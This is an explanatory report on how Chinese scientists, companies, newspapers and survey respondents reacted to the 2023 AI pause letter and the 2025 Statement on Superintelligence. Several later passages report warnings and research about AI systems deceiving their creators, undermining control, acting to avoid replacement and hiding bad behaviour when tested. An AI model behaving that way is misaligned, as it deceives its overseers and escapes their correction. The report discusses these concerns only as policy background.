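# Chinese reactions to the 2023 AI pause letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

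## What the two statements asked for and who in China signed them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published appeals to hold back the most powerful kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) in March 2023 and October 2025, and invited anyone who agreed to sign them. FLI was founded in 2014, and its president is Max Tegmark, an MIT physics professor who works on AI. The 2023 open letter (the pause letter) asked for a break of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that the American company OpenAI had released that month. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Most of the well-known signatories are Westerners, but some scientists in China also signed. People in China have disagreed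 over whether such appeals express a caution they share, ask for something impractical, or serve to hold China back.

### The terms of the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked "all AI labs" to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the long, expensive computation in which a model learns from data. In practice, the request concerned few labs. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which answers critics, refers to "a very small pool of actors" able to train such systems and adds that the pause would not affect products already on the market. In March 2023, Chinese developers, like most others, had models well short of GPT-4, so they had nothing to stop yet.

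The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but the letter named neither the actors nor any country. Laboratories were to agree on a pause among themselves. If they could not do so quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium", though FLI did not specify which governments. An American moratorium alone would have met these terms only if no laboratory elsewhere counted as a key actor, so the proposal implicitly involved China from the start. FLI also did not define precisely which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". It suggested measuring the total computation used in a training run and stopping runs above some threshold, but gave no figure.

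The letter set a minimum length of six months for the pause but no test for ending it. FLI wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it did not make the restart depend on their finishing. FLI also wrote in the letter that powerful systems should wait until people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. One could read this as the real condition, in which case six months was never going to be enough. FLI largely conceded this, since it also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm, and expected all this to "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

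FLI also responded to the fear that a pause would let other countries catch up, saying that six months is too short for that. This fear is roughly the reverse of the containment charge, the claim that Westerners call for a slowdown to stop China from catching up.

### The terms of the Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence under a short preamble. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It sets no time limit on the ban.

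FLI also did not say who should impose the ban, to whom it should apply, who would certify that scientists agree, or which public has to approve. FLI's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), cited a poll in which 64% of American respondents held that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A Chinese reader might fairly ask whether Chinese opinion would count. The announcement also defined superintelligence a little less strictly than the preamble, as outperforming all humans on "most" cognitive tasks rather than "essentially all".

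Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both texts, said in the same announcement that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is softer than the sentence he signed, which uses the word "prohibition".

The Statement asks for much more than the pause letter did, since the ban might never end, but it would affect less of the work companies were already doing. The pause would have stopped training runs that a handful of companies could start immediately. Nobody had a superintelligence in 2025, so a company could sign the Statement and go on building chatbots, medical tools or a better general model than last year's. The Statement gives no threshold for how much better a model can be before the ban applies, not even a suggested one like the computation count of 2023.

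### Dates and numbers of signatures

FLI's website dates the two texts 22 March 2023 and 22 September 2025, but both were published later. The pause letter came out on Wednesday 29 March, according to DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). Two days later, Reuters described it as "dated March 22" in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In its answers to critics, FLI said it had sent the letter out under embargo and somebody shared it on social media too soon, so 22 March is most likely the date on the embargoed text.

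The one-month gap in 2025 is harder to explain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives 22 October as the release date. So does *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai on the risks and ethics of superintelligence. More than 800 people had signed by launch day, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, so FLI had presumably been circulating the text beforehand, possibly since September. The September date may also be a mistake. The dates on FLI's website don't help much, since Hardin's announcement says FLI is launching the initiative "today" but is dated 27 March 2026.

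The pause letter has more than 30,000 signatures. It already had 27,565 by 5 May 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued it as a PDF with a selection of its most prominent signatories. The Statement soon had more. FLI reported almost 65,000 names in its newsletter, Yang and colleagues found more than 130,000 on 5 February 2026, and the latest figure on FLI's website is 134,015. These are world totals, with no separate count for China. FLI offered the pause letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but apparently not in Chinese. The Statement has a Chinese-language page, which the Fudan report cites.

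### Chinese signatories of the pause letter

Anyone could add a name to the letter, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted that some people maliciously added other people's names before its release. FLI now filters out spam and duplicates, checks e-mail addresses and has staff review the remaining signatures. It marks a signature as verified only after contact with the person or a public declaration. The best evidence that a Chinese scientist signed is therefore that FLI includes the scientist among the names it puts forward, or that the scientist has confirmed signing.

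Zeng Yi (Yi Zeng in Western order) signed both statements. FLI included him in its May 2023 selection as a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, where he directed a laboratory for brain-inspired AI and a centre for AI ethics and governance. He had also led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, a 2019 ethics code, and sat on a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics. In *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), Shen (2023) interviewed him for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao and asked why he had signed the 2023 letter. He defended the pause as time to deal with risks that developers had not prepared for.

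FLI's selection also includes Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong. He held a chair in materials science and engineering and was associate dean for research in the engineering faculty, so he signed more as a senior academic than as an AI specialist.

An April 2023 article in the South China Morning Post, *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, gives four more names. Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at the Nanjing University of Science and Technology, told the Hong Kong newspaper that he had signed but did not agree with everything in the letter. The article also lists two start-up leaders among the signatories: Zhao Yaxiong, formerly of Amazon and then chief executive of the cloud-software company Tricorder Observability, and Chen Yongli, founder of Edgenesis, which works on connecting everyday devices to the internet. The evidence is a little thinner for Cai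 Hengjin, a professor at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of Wuhan University. The article says he shared the concerns of "many other Chinese signatories", which implies that he had signed without quite stating it. His full name and post come from a reprint, Communications Today's *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*.

Of these six, Zeng had the clearest role in AI policy. None ran a company that was training a rival to GPT-4, so the list does not include the people a pause would have bound if it had extended to China.

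Three more senior figures, all at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed in 2025: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former technology executive Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Xue Lan. There is no confirmation that any of them also signed the 2023 letter. None is in FLI's selection of prominent names, though that is not the full list. Yao's absence is fairly strong evidence that he did not sign, because FLI put Yoshua Bengio at the top of the selection as a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which Yao has also won. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in spring 2023, but that statement warns of extinction and does not ask for a pause, so signing it is not evidence that they signed FLI's letter.

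### Chinese signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence

Yao signed the 2025 statement, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter named him alongside Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, lists him among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of Chinese institutions that represents the country abroad and advises its government. The evidence that Zhang Ya-Qin signed is a report in Asia Business Daily, which describes him as a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The report is credible because Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists him and Yao as founding members of the International Dialogues on AI Safety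 (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on joint warnings since 2023.

Yao signed FLI's text as an individual, as did everyone else discussed here, and nothing supports reading his signature as a signal from Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment found the association's leaders credible when they claimed government backing, but called the exact relationship unclear. The job titles printed beside the names identify the signatories without committing their universities, their companies or the government. Signing also did not commit a person to every word. FLI said that not all signatories of the pause letter agreed with it completely, and that most first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign.

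Whether Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed in 2025 is unconfirmed. Xue's signature would be notable because he is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua and director of the university's Institute for AI International Governance, according to the participants' page of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and he advises the State Council, China's cabinet, from outside. Neither man is among the signatories mentioned in FLI's newsletter or Asia Business Daily. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI safety nonprofit, collects evidence of this kind. It includes Zeng's signature on the pause letter but no 2025 signature by either man. This omission is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the memo also leaves out Yao's signature, which FLI has confirmed. Zeng sympathises with the Statement's aim. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence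 development* (2026), he argued for slowing down until there is a foundation for safety. The editor's introduction mentions the call for a prohibition but not whether Zeng had signed it.

The most important open question is whether the head of a leading Chinese AI company signed the Statement. Among the AI company executives who signed, FLI's newsletter listed Emad Mostaque, formerly head of the British company Stability AI, and a "Peng Zhang", with no company beside the name. The chief executive of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), one of China's leading developers of large models, is Zhang Peng, which is the same name in Chinese order. If he is the signatory, the head of a Chinese company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day) has backed a ban on the field's most ambitious goal, which would be much more surprising than another professor signing. But the name is common,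 and nothing else connects the two. Zhang's own remarks do not help much. About three weeks before the Statement came out, he said, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*, that superintelligence was too vague a concept to pin to a date, and that by 2030 AI would probably surpass humans only in some respects. Someone with that view might sign a ban because it would not affect him for years, or might not bother to sign for the same reason.

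## How the pause letter was received in China in 2023

People in China who debated the pause letter mainly argued about whether AI was already dangerous and whether anyone would stop developing it. Hardly anyone seems to have asked whether the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was trying to hold China back.

### Why the signatories wanted a pause

Zeng Yi gave the fullest explanation of his views. He told Shen in the Wenhui Bao interview of 12 May 2023 that companies were all rushing into large models while few people talked about preventing the risks. He thought generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) was moving so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He considered a six-month pause necessary, worth trying and much better than no preparation. But he thought it was not enough, because he doubted that anyone could think through the risks and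 guard against them in that time.

Zeng called current AI an information-processing tool that only seems intelligent and has no real understanding. If you tell a chatbot that you are unhappy, it may ask how to cheer you up, and you may feel that it understands emotion, but according to Zeng it has only linked one piece of text to another. He worried that people could use such a tool to produce fakes until nobody trusted their own eyes and ears, and that they could give it responsibilities that no tool can bear. His case for a pause therefore does not depend on AI approaching human intelligence. It fits FLI's proposal slightly awkwardly, though, because GPT-4 could already write convincing falsehoods and would have stayed on the market throughout the pause.

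Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University told the South China Morning Post that some people had expected AI to take decades or centuries to grow beyond our imagination, but "we only have a couple of years". He feared that an AI trained entirely on human writing would inherit humanity's bad nature and might have no compassion for us. He proposed that humans spend the remaining time evolving alongside AI in the metaverse and coaching it to be good, whereas FLI wanted audited safety protocols.

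The other signatories had smaller worries. Zhang Yizhe hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models, and expected GPT-4 and its successors to cost many people their jobs. Zhao Yaxiong disliked the new practice of using ChatGPT to grade research papers, because it meant people had begun to let AI judge human work. Alfonso Ngan wanted time for universities to rethink assessment and homework. The University of Hong Kong was asking its students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it decided on a policy. FLI's pause would not have helped universities much with this, since ChatGPT would have stayed available.

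### Newspapers and companies

On 3 April 2023 the Chinese state newspaper China Daily published an unsigned column, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), which urged the world to press a "suspension button" for giant AI systems. It called this "the only way" to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable, a stronger claim than FLI had made. This is limited evidence of Chinese support for a pause, however, because China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners, and the column did not mention China or ask any Chinese company to stop. According to the caption of the accompanying photograph, leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause.

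Executives from two Chinese AI companies spoke on 30 March, the day after the letter came out, at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in southern China. According to China Daily (2023), Du Lan, a senior vice-president of iFlytek, did not want GPT-4-related technology to stop or slow down. Once a technology advances, she said, "there is no way to stop or reverse it", but she wanted more effort to make AI safe and controllable. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of Baidu, which had already launched a ChatGPT rival, Ernie Bot, said Chinese companies should act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much. Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University, told the forum that people should embrace technological change, which might leave fewer jobs but would give them more chance to enjoy life.

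Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was blunter. Liu (2023) reported his post that day on Weibo, a Chinese social network, in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*. Zhou argued that the biggest security risk was failing to develop such models, because they would start a new industrial revolution and make the countries that had them more competitive. He said Chinese companies were still two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early for them to worry about the dangers. He also said that the evolution of AI no longer depended on any individual's will (Global Times, *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge*, 2023).

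The two-year gap is a strange reason to oppose this letter, since companies that far behind had nothing to pause. Zhou may have read the letter as a call to fear AI in general, and others also read it broadly. China Daily's reporters described the companies as refusing a pause in "GPT-4 technology", which is much more than FLI had asked for. Zhou also had a commercial interest, since his company was building a large model. But he was clearly sincere about competitiveness, and that concern does count against a pause if you think, as he did, that the technology will decide which countries prosper.

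Global Times also reported an objection on principle from Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He thought nobody should call for a halt to technological progress, because human civilisation ought to be able to move forward. The article ended with the science ministry's promise to keep giving AI strong support, but officials had made that promise on 24 February, more than a month before the letter, so it was not the government's answer to FLI.

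Much of the other coverage just relayed what Westerners were saying. CGTN (2023), the English-language service of China's state broadcaster, ran Reuters' story about four AI experts who were unhappy that FLI had cited their work. Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, reposted a summary of the letter with its full English text. The summary's writer sympathized with the letter and suggested that if even the makers of these systems could not fully understand or control them, development might really have become an out-of-control race.

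Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) used the letter to teach English vocabulary. Its *【中国论坛热词解码】(第87期)专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023), part of a series explaining current phrases, taught readers "moratorium", "hiatus" and "pump the brakes" with sentences from British and American news outlets. In the introduction, the editors expected it to be very hard to persuade the wider technology community to pause, and thought governments unlikely to act quickly.

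### Scholars who thought the alarm premature

Liang Zheng, deputy dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, also spoke to Shen, for an article that ran beside the interview with Zeng. He described the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it arrives, and once the effects are visible, it is too late or too expensive to act. Liang thought people had escaped this dilemma many times by adjusting the rules as they went. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars went on general sale, and they were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. He conceded that generative AI was arriving unusually fast, but he thought the response had been reasonably prompt and saw no need to worry too much.

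Liang and Zeng largely agreed about what the models were. Liang compared intelligence to a ball. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had covered a pinpoint of it, he said, and large language models only the outer layer, far from the core. This is close to Zeng's view that the models merely seem intelligent. They differed over whether institutions could keep up. If a new risk can become real within weeks, as Zeng believed, adding safety features later, as carmakers did with airbags, is a poor plan. The comparison with cars works only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from. Liang had no real answer to that, and Zeng did not explain what developers would get done in a six-month pause that they could not do while continuing their work.

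Zhang Weiqiang, who headed AI governance research at the Tsinghua spin-off RealAI, told Shen that a chatbot talking nonsense is a sign of a technical defect, not self-awareness. But he did not think this made the models safe. RealAI had recently made a Meta image-recognition model fail by feeding it a few deliberately misleading examples, and he thought companies racing to release models paid too little attention to such weaknesses. RealAI sold safety testing, so one would expect it to favour more testing over a halt.

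The most direct statement that a pause was premature came from Bi Qi, chief expert at the state-owned operator China Telecom. Zhang and Yang reported his view in *环球时报专访AI业内人士* ("Global Times interviews AI insiders"), published in the Chinese-language edition of Global Times on 19 May. Bi thought it was far too early to consider a pause because ChatGPT reasoned much worse than people do and had no drive of its own, so it could not compete with humanity. But he also said that AI able to teach and motivate itself might be a nightmare for humanity. His objection to a pause therefore depended on his belief that AI did not yet have those abilities.

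Some critics wanted to slow down but thought FLI was worried about the wrong danger. Zhang (2023) wrote in *What Should We Really Worry About Facing Large AI Models?*, on the Chinese business site EqualOcean, that slowing down a bit was necessary but that the industry would never agree to six months. He worried less about the technology itself than about a few large firms gaining control of the models, polluting the supply of information and wasting energy. He argued that talk of AI causing harm obscured the fact that people had decided to release it. He still preferred OpenAI's approach of releasing models and learning from experience, provided that the laboratories disclosed more about how they trained them.

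### The survey of 566 people

Shortly after the letter came out, two centres where Zeng worked, the Center for Long-term AI and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, put an anonymous questionnaire online. By 4 April, 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered it. The second centre's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, with Zeng as first author, reports the results. The head counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

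| Answer on the pause | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| No answer published | 6.88% | 39 |

Zeng's team combined the first two groups and found slightly more support for a pause (33.04%) than opposition (30.57%). Adding the people who expected no effect to the opponents would instead give a 60% majority that did not back a pause. Neither grouping is quite fair, because a person can think a pause is desirable and also expect it to fail. The figures show only that about a third of the respondents wanted some kind of pause.

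Supporters raised most of the fears in the letter, from unemployment and misuse to the destruction of the world. They also complained that development was too fast for regulators and that nobody really understood the models. Opponents and doubters wrote that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, that China could develop and govern AI at the same time, or that truly stopping was impossible. Some called the appeal "just a show". A few thought large models were too overrated to fear and did not want the state to favour them in its funding.

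Respondents agreed far more about rules. When the team asked whether every large model used in "social services" should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance, 90.81% said yes. Support was 81.43% among people who worked on large models and 82.66% among those who opposed the pause. The question was easy to agree with because it named no particular rule or trade-off. But support for rules did not come simply from fear of AI, since 86.04% of respondents expected continued work on large models to be good for society and 84.1% expected it to be good for themselves. Their average opinion was probably closer to Liang's position, that AI should be regulated while development continues, than to Zeng's.

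The survey may not reflect wider Chinese opinion, because its respondents were informed people who chose to answer, not a random sample of the public. About 92% had known about giant AI models before they took part, and 85% had at least tried a product based on one. Zeng had signed the letter, and his team did not explain how it found the respondents. If they heard of the questionnaire through his circles, the sample probably leaned towards caution, which would make it more notable that two-thirds did not choose a pause.

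The write-up is also inconsistent about one figure. It reports in one passage that 45.71% of the people who opposed the pause worked on large models, and in another that 45.71% of the people who worked on large models opposed the pause. The second version must be right, because no whole number of people out of 173 opponents comes to 45.71%, while 32 out of 70 does. A total of 70 large-model workers also fits the reported 81.43% of them who wanted mandatory rules, which would be 57 people. If so, fewer than one in five opponents worked on large models, and it would be wrong to attribute the opposition to people protecting their jobs.

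A second slip matters more for the containment charge. Zeng's team reported that 0.15% of participants considered large models dangerous as a tool of competition between nations, but that is less than one person out of 566 (0.18%). The team may have counted comments instead of people. Either way, at most one or two respondents raised this concern, and they gave it as a reason to support the pause. They feared the rivalry and did not accuse FLI of using the letter to win it.

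### Suspicions about motives

None of the Chinese critics above accused FLI of trying to hold China back, and no Chinese article from March to May 2023 has been found that does. Someone on Weibo very likely did, but posts from that spring are now hard to search. Zeng's team chose which comments to publish, and it had little reason to include an attack on a letter that Zeng had signed.

Even so, missing records are unlikely to explain the silence in Global Times. The paper is known for its nationalism, and it gave space to opponents of a pause in both March and May. In the May interviews, Bi said that an American embargo on computing hardware would cause China some difficulty, and Zhou thought it not very likely that foreigners could choke off China's supply of the technology. Both men were thinking about American pressure, but neither connected it with the letter. That connection would have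 been odd, since the laboratories FLI wanted to stop were mostly American.

Some American politicians had the opposite suspicion, that a pause would help China. On the day the letter appeared, Mike Rounds, the leading Republican in the Senate's AI caucus, worried that China would advance while the United States paused, according to Fox News' *Musk’s push to halt AI development makes no sense*. TechTarget reported that he said at a Senate hearing a few weeks later that "the greater risk is taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead". Vivek Ramaswamy, then running for president, told Fox News that Americans would be in more danger if American companies paused and China did not.

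Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among those who said that a pause would only benefit China. On 11 April, China published draft rules under which companies would have to pass an official security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Fortune (2023) replied to Schmidt and the others that day, pointing out that China was limiting itself. This was a fair reply to anyone who thought Chinese companies were unrestricted, but only a partial one, because the draft dealt with what companies could offer the public and did not limit the size of the models they trained.

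While these Americans discussed what a pause would do, *Halting AI* (Das, 2023), an article on the Indian news site Firstpost, questioned why Chinese scientists supported one. It pointed to the signatories whom the South China Morning Post had interviewed and suggested that China shared an "ulterior motive" with Elon Musk, the best-known signatory. According to the article, Musk wanted to delay OpenAI because he was preparing a competitor, while China had reason to want the leader to pause because it could not buy the latest processors and would struggle to build anything better than GPT-4.

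Das was right that China was behind and short of chips, and Zhou said much the same about the gap. But China's position isn't evidence of what Cai or Ngan wanted, and Das quoted no signatory who mentioned catching up. The theory also doesn't fit who supported the pause. Supporters included a materials scientist in Hong Kong and the founder of an Internet of Things start-up, who had little to gain from delaying OpenAI. Executives at Baidu, iFlytek and Qihoo 360, which had a great deal to gain, argued against the pause in public, although they may have privately welcomed an American delay.

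## Why senior Chinese scientists backed a ban, and how China received it

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are the two senior Chinese scientists known to have signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Neither seems to have explained publicly why, so the best guide to their reasons is the several earlier warnings about AI that they and a few colleagues signed between 2023 and 2025. Some of those warnings already asked for prohibitions.

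### From a warning to prohibitions

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed the Statement on AI Risk, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among the signatories, the third being Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The Center for AI Safety also lists Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. The statement committed its signatories to little, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic continued to build bigger models after their chief executives signed it.

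That October, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in convening the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Yao, Zhang and Zeng signed the resulting statement, as did FLI's president, Max Tegmark, two years before FLI called for a ban. The signatories wanted governments to register the most capable models and to draw red lines. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately.

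Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang directed, published the statement in Chinese and English. The English version says the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the slightly stronger Chinese version says they believe it will. The difference may just be loose translation, but nobody had toned the warning down for Chinese readers.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, came closer to a ban. The signatories recommended prohibiting the development of AI that could autonomously copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. These prohibitions concern particular dangerous abilities, whereas FLI's concerns a general level of intelligence. But many researchers expect AI that improves itself to be the quickest route to superintelligence,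 so anyone who wanted to prohibit self-improving AI was already close to supporting a ban on superintelligence.

Xue Lan also signed in Beijing. According to IDAIS, the signatories there included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Zhang Peng's signature makes it more plausible that he is the "Peng Zhang" whom FLI named among the executives who signed in 2025, because he had already supported prohibiting some kinds of AI alongside several people who later signed FLI's text. It doesn't confirm that he signed the 2025 statement.

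In May 2024 Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and 22 others published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Tsinghua University's bilingual text, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. The researchers estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and asked big technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to it. They also proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed, whereas the pause letter had no comparable test for when to resume.

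The signatories of the third IDAIS statement, agreed in Venice in September 2024, wanted states eventually to set up an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). Once a model passed a warning threshold, a government could require the developer to get independent experts to approve its safety case before continuing training. FLI's condition of broad scientific agreement is similar, but it applies to superintelligence as a whole.

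The table shows what the four best-known Chinese scientists signed or co-wrote. A dash means that there is no record of their doing so.

| Text | Yao | Zhang Ya-Qin | Zeng | Xue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Science paper, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
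| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

By 2025 the worry was more specifically about deception. In June, Yao warned that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", and he called for attention to existential risks. MIRI quotes these remarks from the South China Morning Post. In July he and Xue attended an IDAIS meeting in Shanghai about deception by AI. The resulting statement said that some systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. It called for red lines that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate them. IDAIS marks only one Chinese participant, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, as a signatory in Shanghai. The list is probably incomplete, because it also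 leaves Geoffrey Hinton, the most prominent guest, unmarked.

### Conviction and official roles

This record strongly suggests that Yao and Zhang understood the 2025 statement and signed it deliberately. They were still taking part in the dialogues in April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the best outside study of their circle, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. It traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and concludes that the experts now leading it "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks".

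But warning foreigners about AI is also partly these people's job. Yao, Xue and Fu are leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 with an event on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Its members present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and others. The British and American institutes test new models for dangerous abilities. The Chinese association doesn't seem designed to do that, though some of its member institutions do, and its main function is to represent China in discussions abroad. Its Chinese name, which translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development first. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably backed the association mostly to take part in global discussions.

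It is therefore hard to tell conviction from duty in the IDAIS statements. Officials who met the scientists in Beijing in 2024 "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, so signing probably did not hurt anyone's standing with the government. Signing FLI's statement is better evidence of personal belief, because that statement went beyond anything Beijing was asking for. None of the official Chinese remarks that MIRI collected includes a call to ban superintelligence. The closest is from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who in 2023 wanted to ensure that humanity could "press the stop button at critical moments".

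Even so, signing required little sacrifice, since a ban would have stopped little work in 2025 and would probably have affected American companies first. The record can't show whether Yao or Zhang would ask a Chinese laboratory to stop if it were in the lead. It also reveals little about what the government would do, since the state can use scientists as representatives without taking their advice.

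### Zeng Yi in People's Daily

The most prominent Chinese discussion of the Statement appeared on 9 January 2026 in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, interviewed Zeng. He began by asking why so many scientists and public figures had signed. Peng called the Statement an appeal to "postpone" (暂缓) superintelligence. China Daily, which published English excerpts on 12 February, called it a "temporary 'prohibition'". Both are a little milder than the original, which sets no time limit.

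Peng then put to Zeng much the same argument that Liang Zheng had made in 2023: past technologies also caused disruption, but people ended up better off as the technologies matured and regulators caught up. Zeng replied that superintelligence would be unlike earlier tools because it might think for itself and exceed human intelligence. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. He also cited research in which existing language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid bad behaviour when they recognised they were being tested. This answers Liang better than Zeng's 2023 reply, which was mainly about speed, because regulators can't adjust the rules to faults that a system hides from them.

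Zeng assumed that superintelligence would be close to a living thing and would develop consciousness. FLI's definition requires neither, and Zeng's argument doesn't really depend on them, since a system without consciousness could still pursue the wrong goal very capably.

Zeng wanted safety to be the first principle of development, built into a model like a gene that nobody can delete, and he opposed weakening safeguards to make a model more capable. He thought that repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating models could deal with familiar problems such as privacy leaks and false information. But he doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, would work on superintelligence. He hoped instead that AI would develop empathy and altruism of its own. He did not explain how to bring this about or check that it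 had happened, which is a serious gap, because a superintelligence that could deceive its makers could also fake empathy. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

The interview became more political when Peng complained that some developed countries had "floored the accelerator" in developing superintelligence. His complaint that rich countries refused to slow down is almost the opposite of the containment charge. Zeng agreed that the world must avoid an arms race and said that countries, especially developed countries with advanced technology, had a duty to prevent reckless development where there were no rules. China calls itself a developing country, so a Chinese reader would take this to mean mainly the United States. China Daily's version leaves out Peng's remark about the accelerator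 and places the greater responsibility on "countries with advanced AI technologies", which could include China.

Zeng concluded that it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush into danger. This is weaker than a ban, and he didn't endorse FLI's wording. He wanted an international institution with real power to coordinate AI governance, and he tied his case to official policy by recommending that the world adopt China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 foreign ministry proposal that supports discussing such an institution within the United Nations. He may agree with the initiative, or he may have mentioned it because a writer in People's Daily is expected to. Either way, citing it allowed him to present slowing down as something China already supported rather than a foreign demand.

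The interview with Zeng shows that, three months after FLI published its Statement, an editor at People's Daily, the party's newspaper, considered the subject safe to discuss and was willing to let a scientist argue for caution at length. It does not mean that the party agrees with Zeng. China Daily added a routine disclaimer, absent from the Chinese original, that the views "don't necessarily represent" its own.

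### Other reactions

The Chinese government does not seem to have responded. Nobody raised the Statement in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 22, 2025*, the ministry's transcript for the day of its release, or in the transcripts for 23 and 24 October. Officials may have commented later or elsewhere, but the ministry did not issue the kind of prompt rejection it gives when it considers a foreign text hostile.

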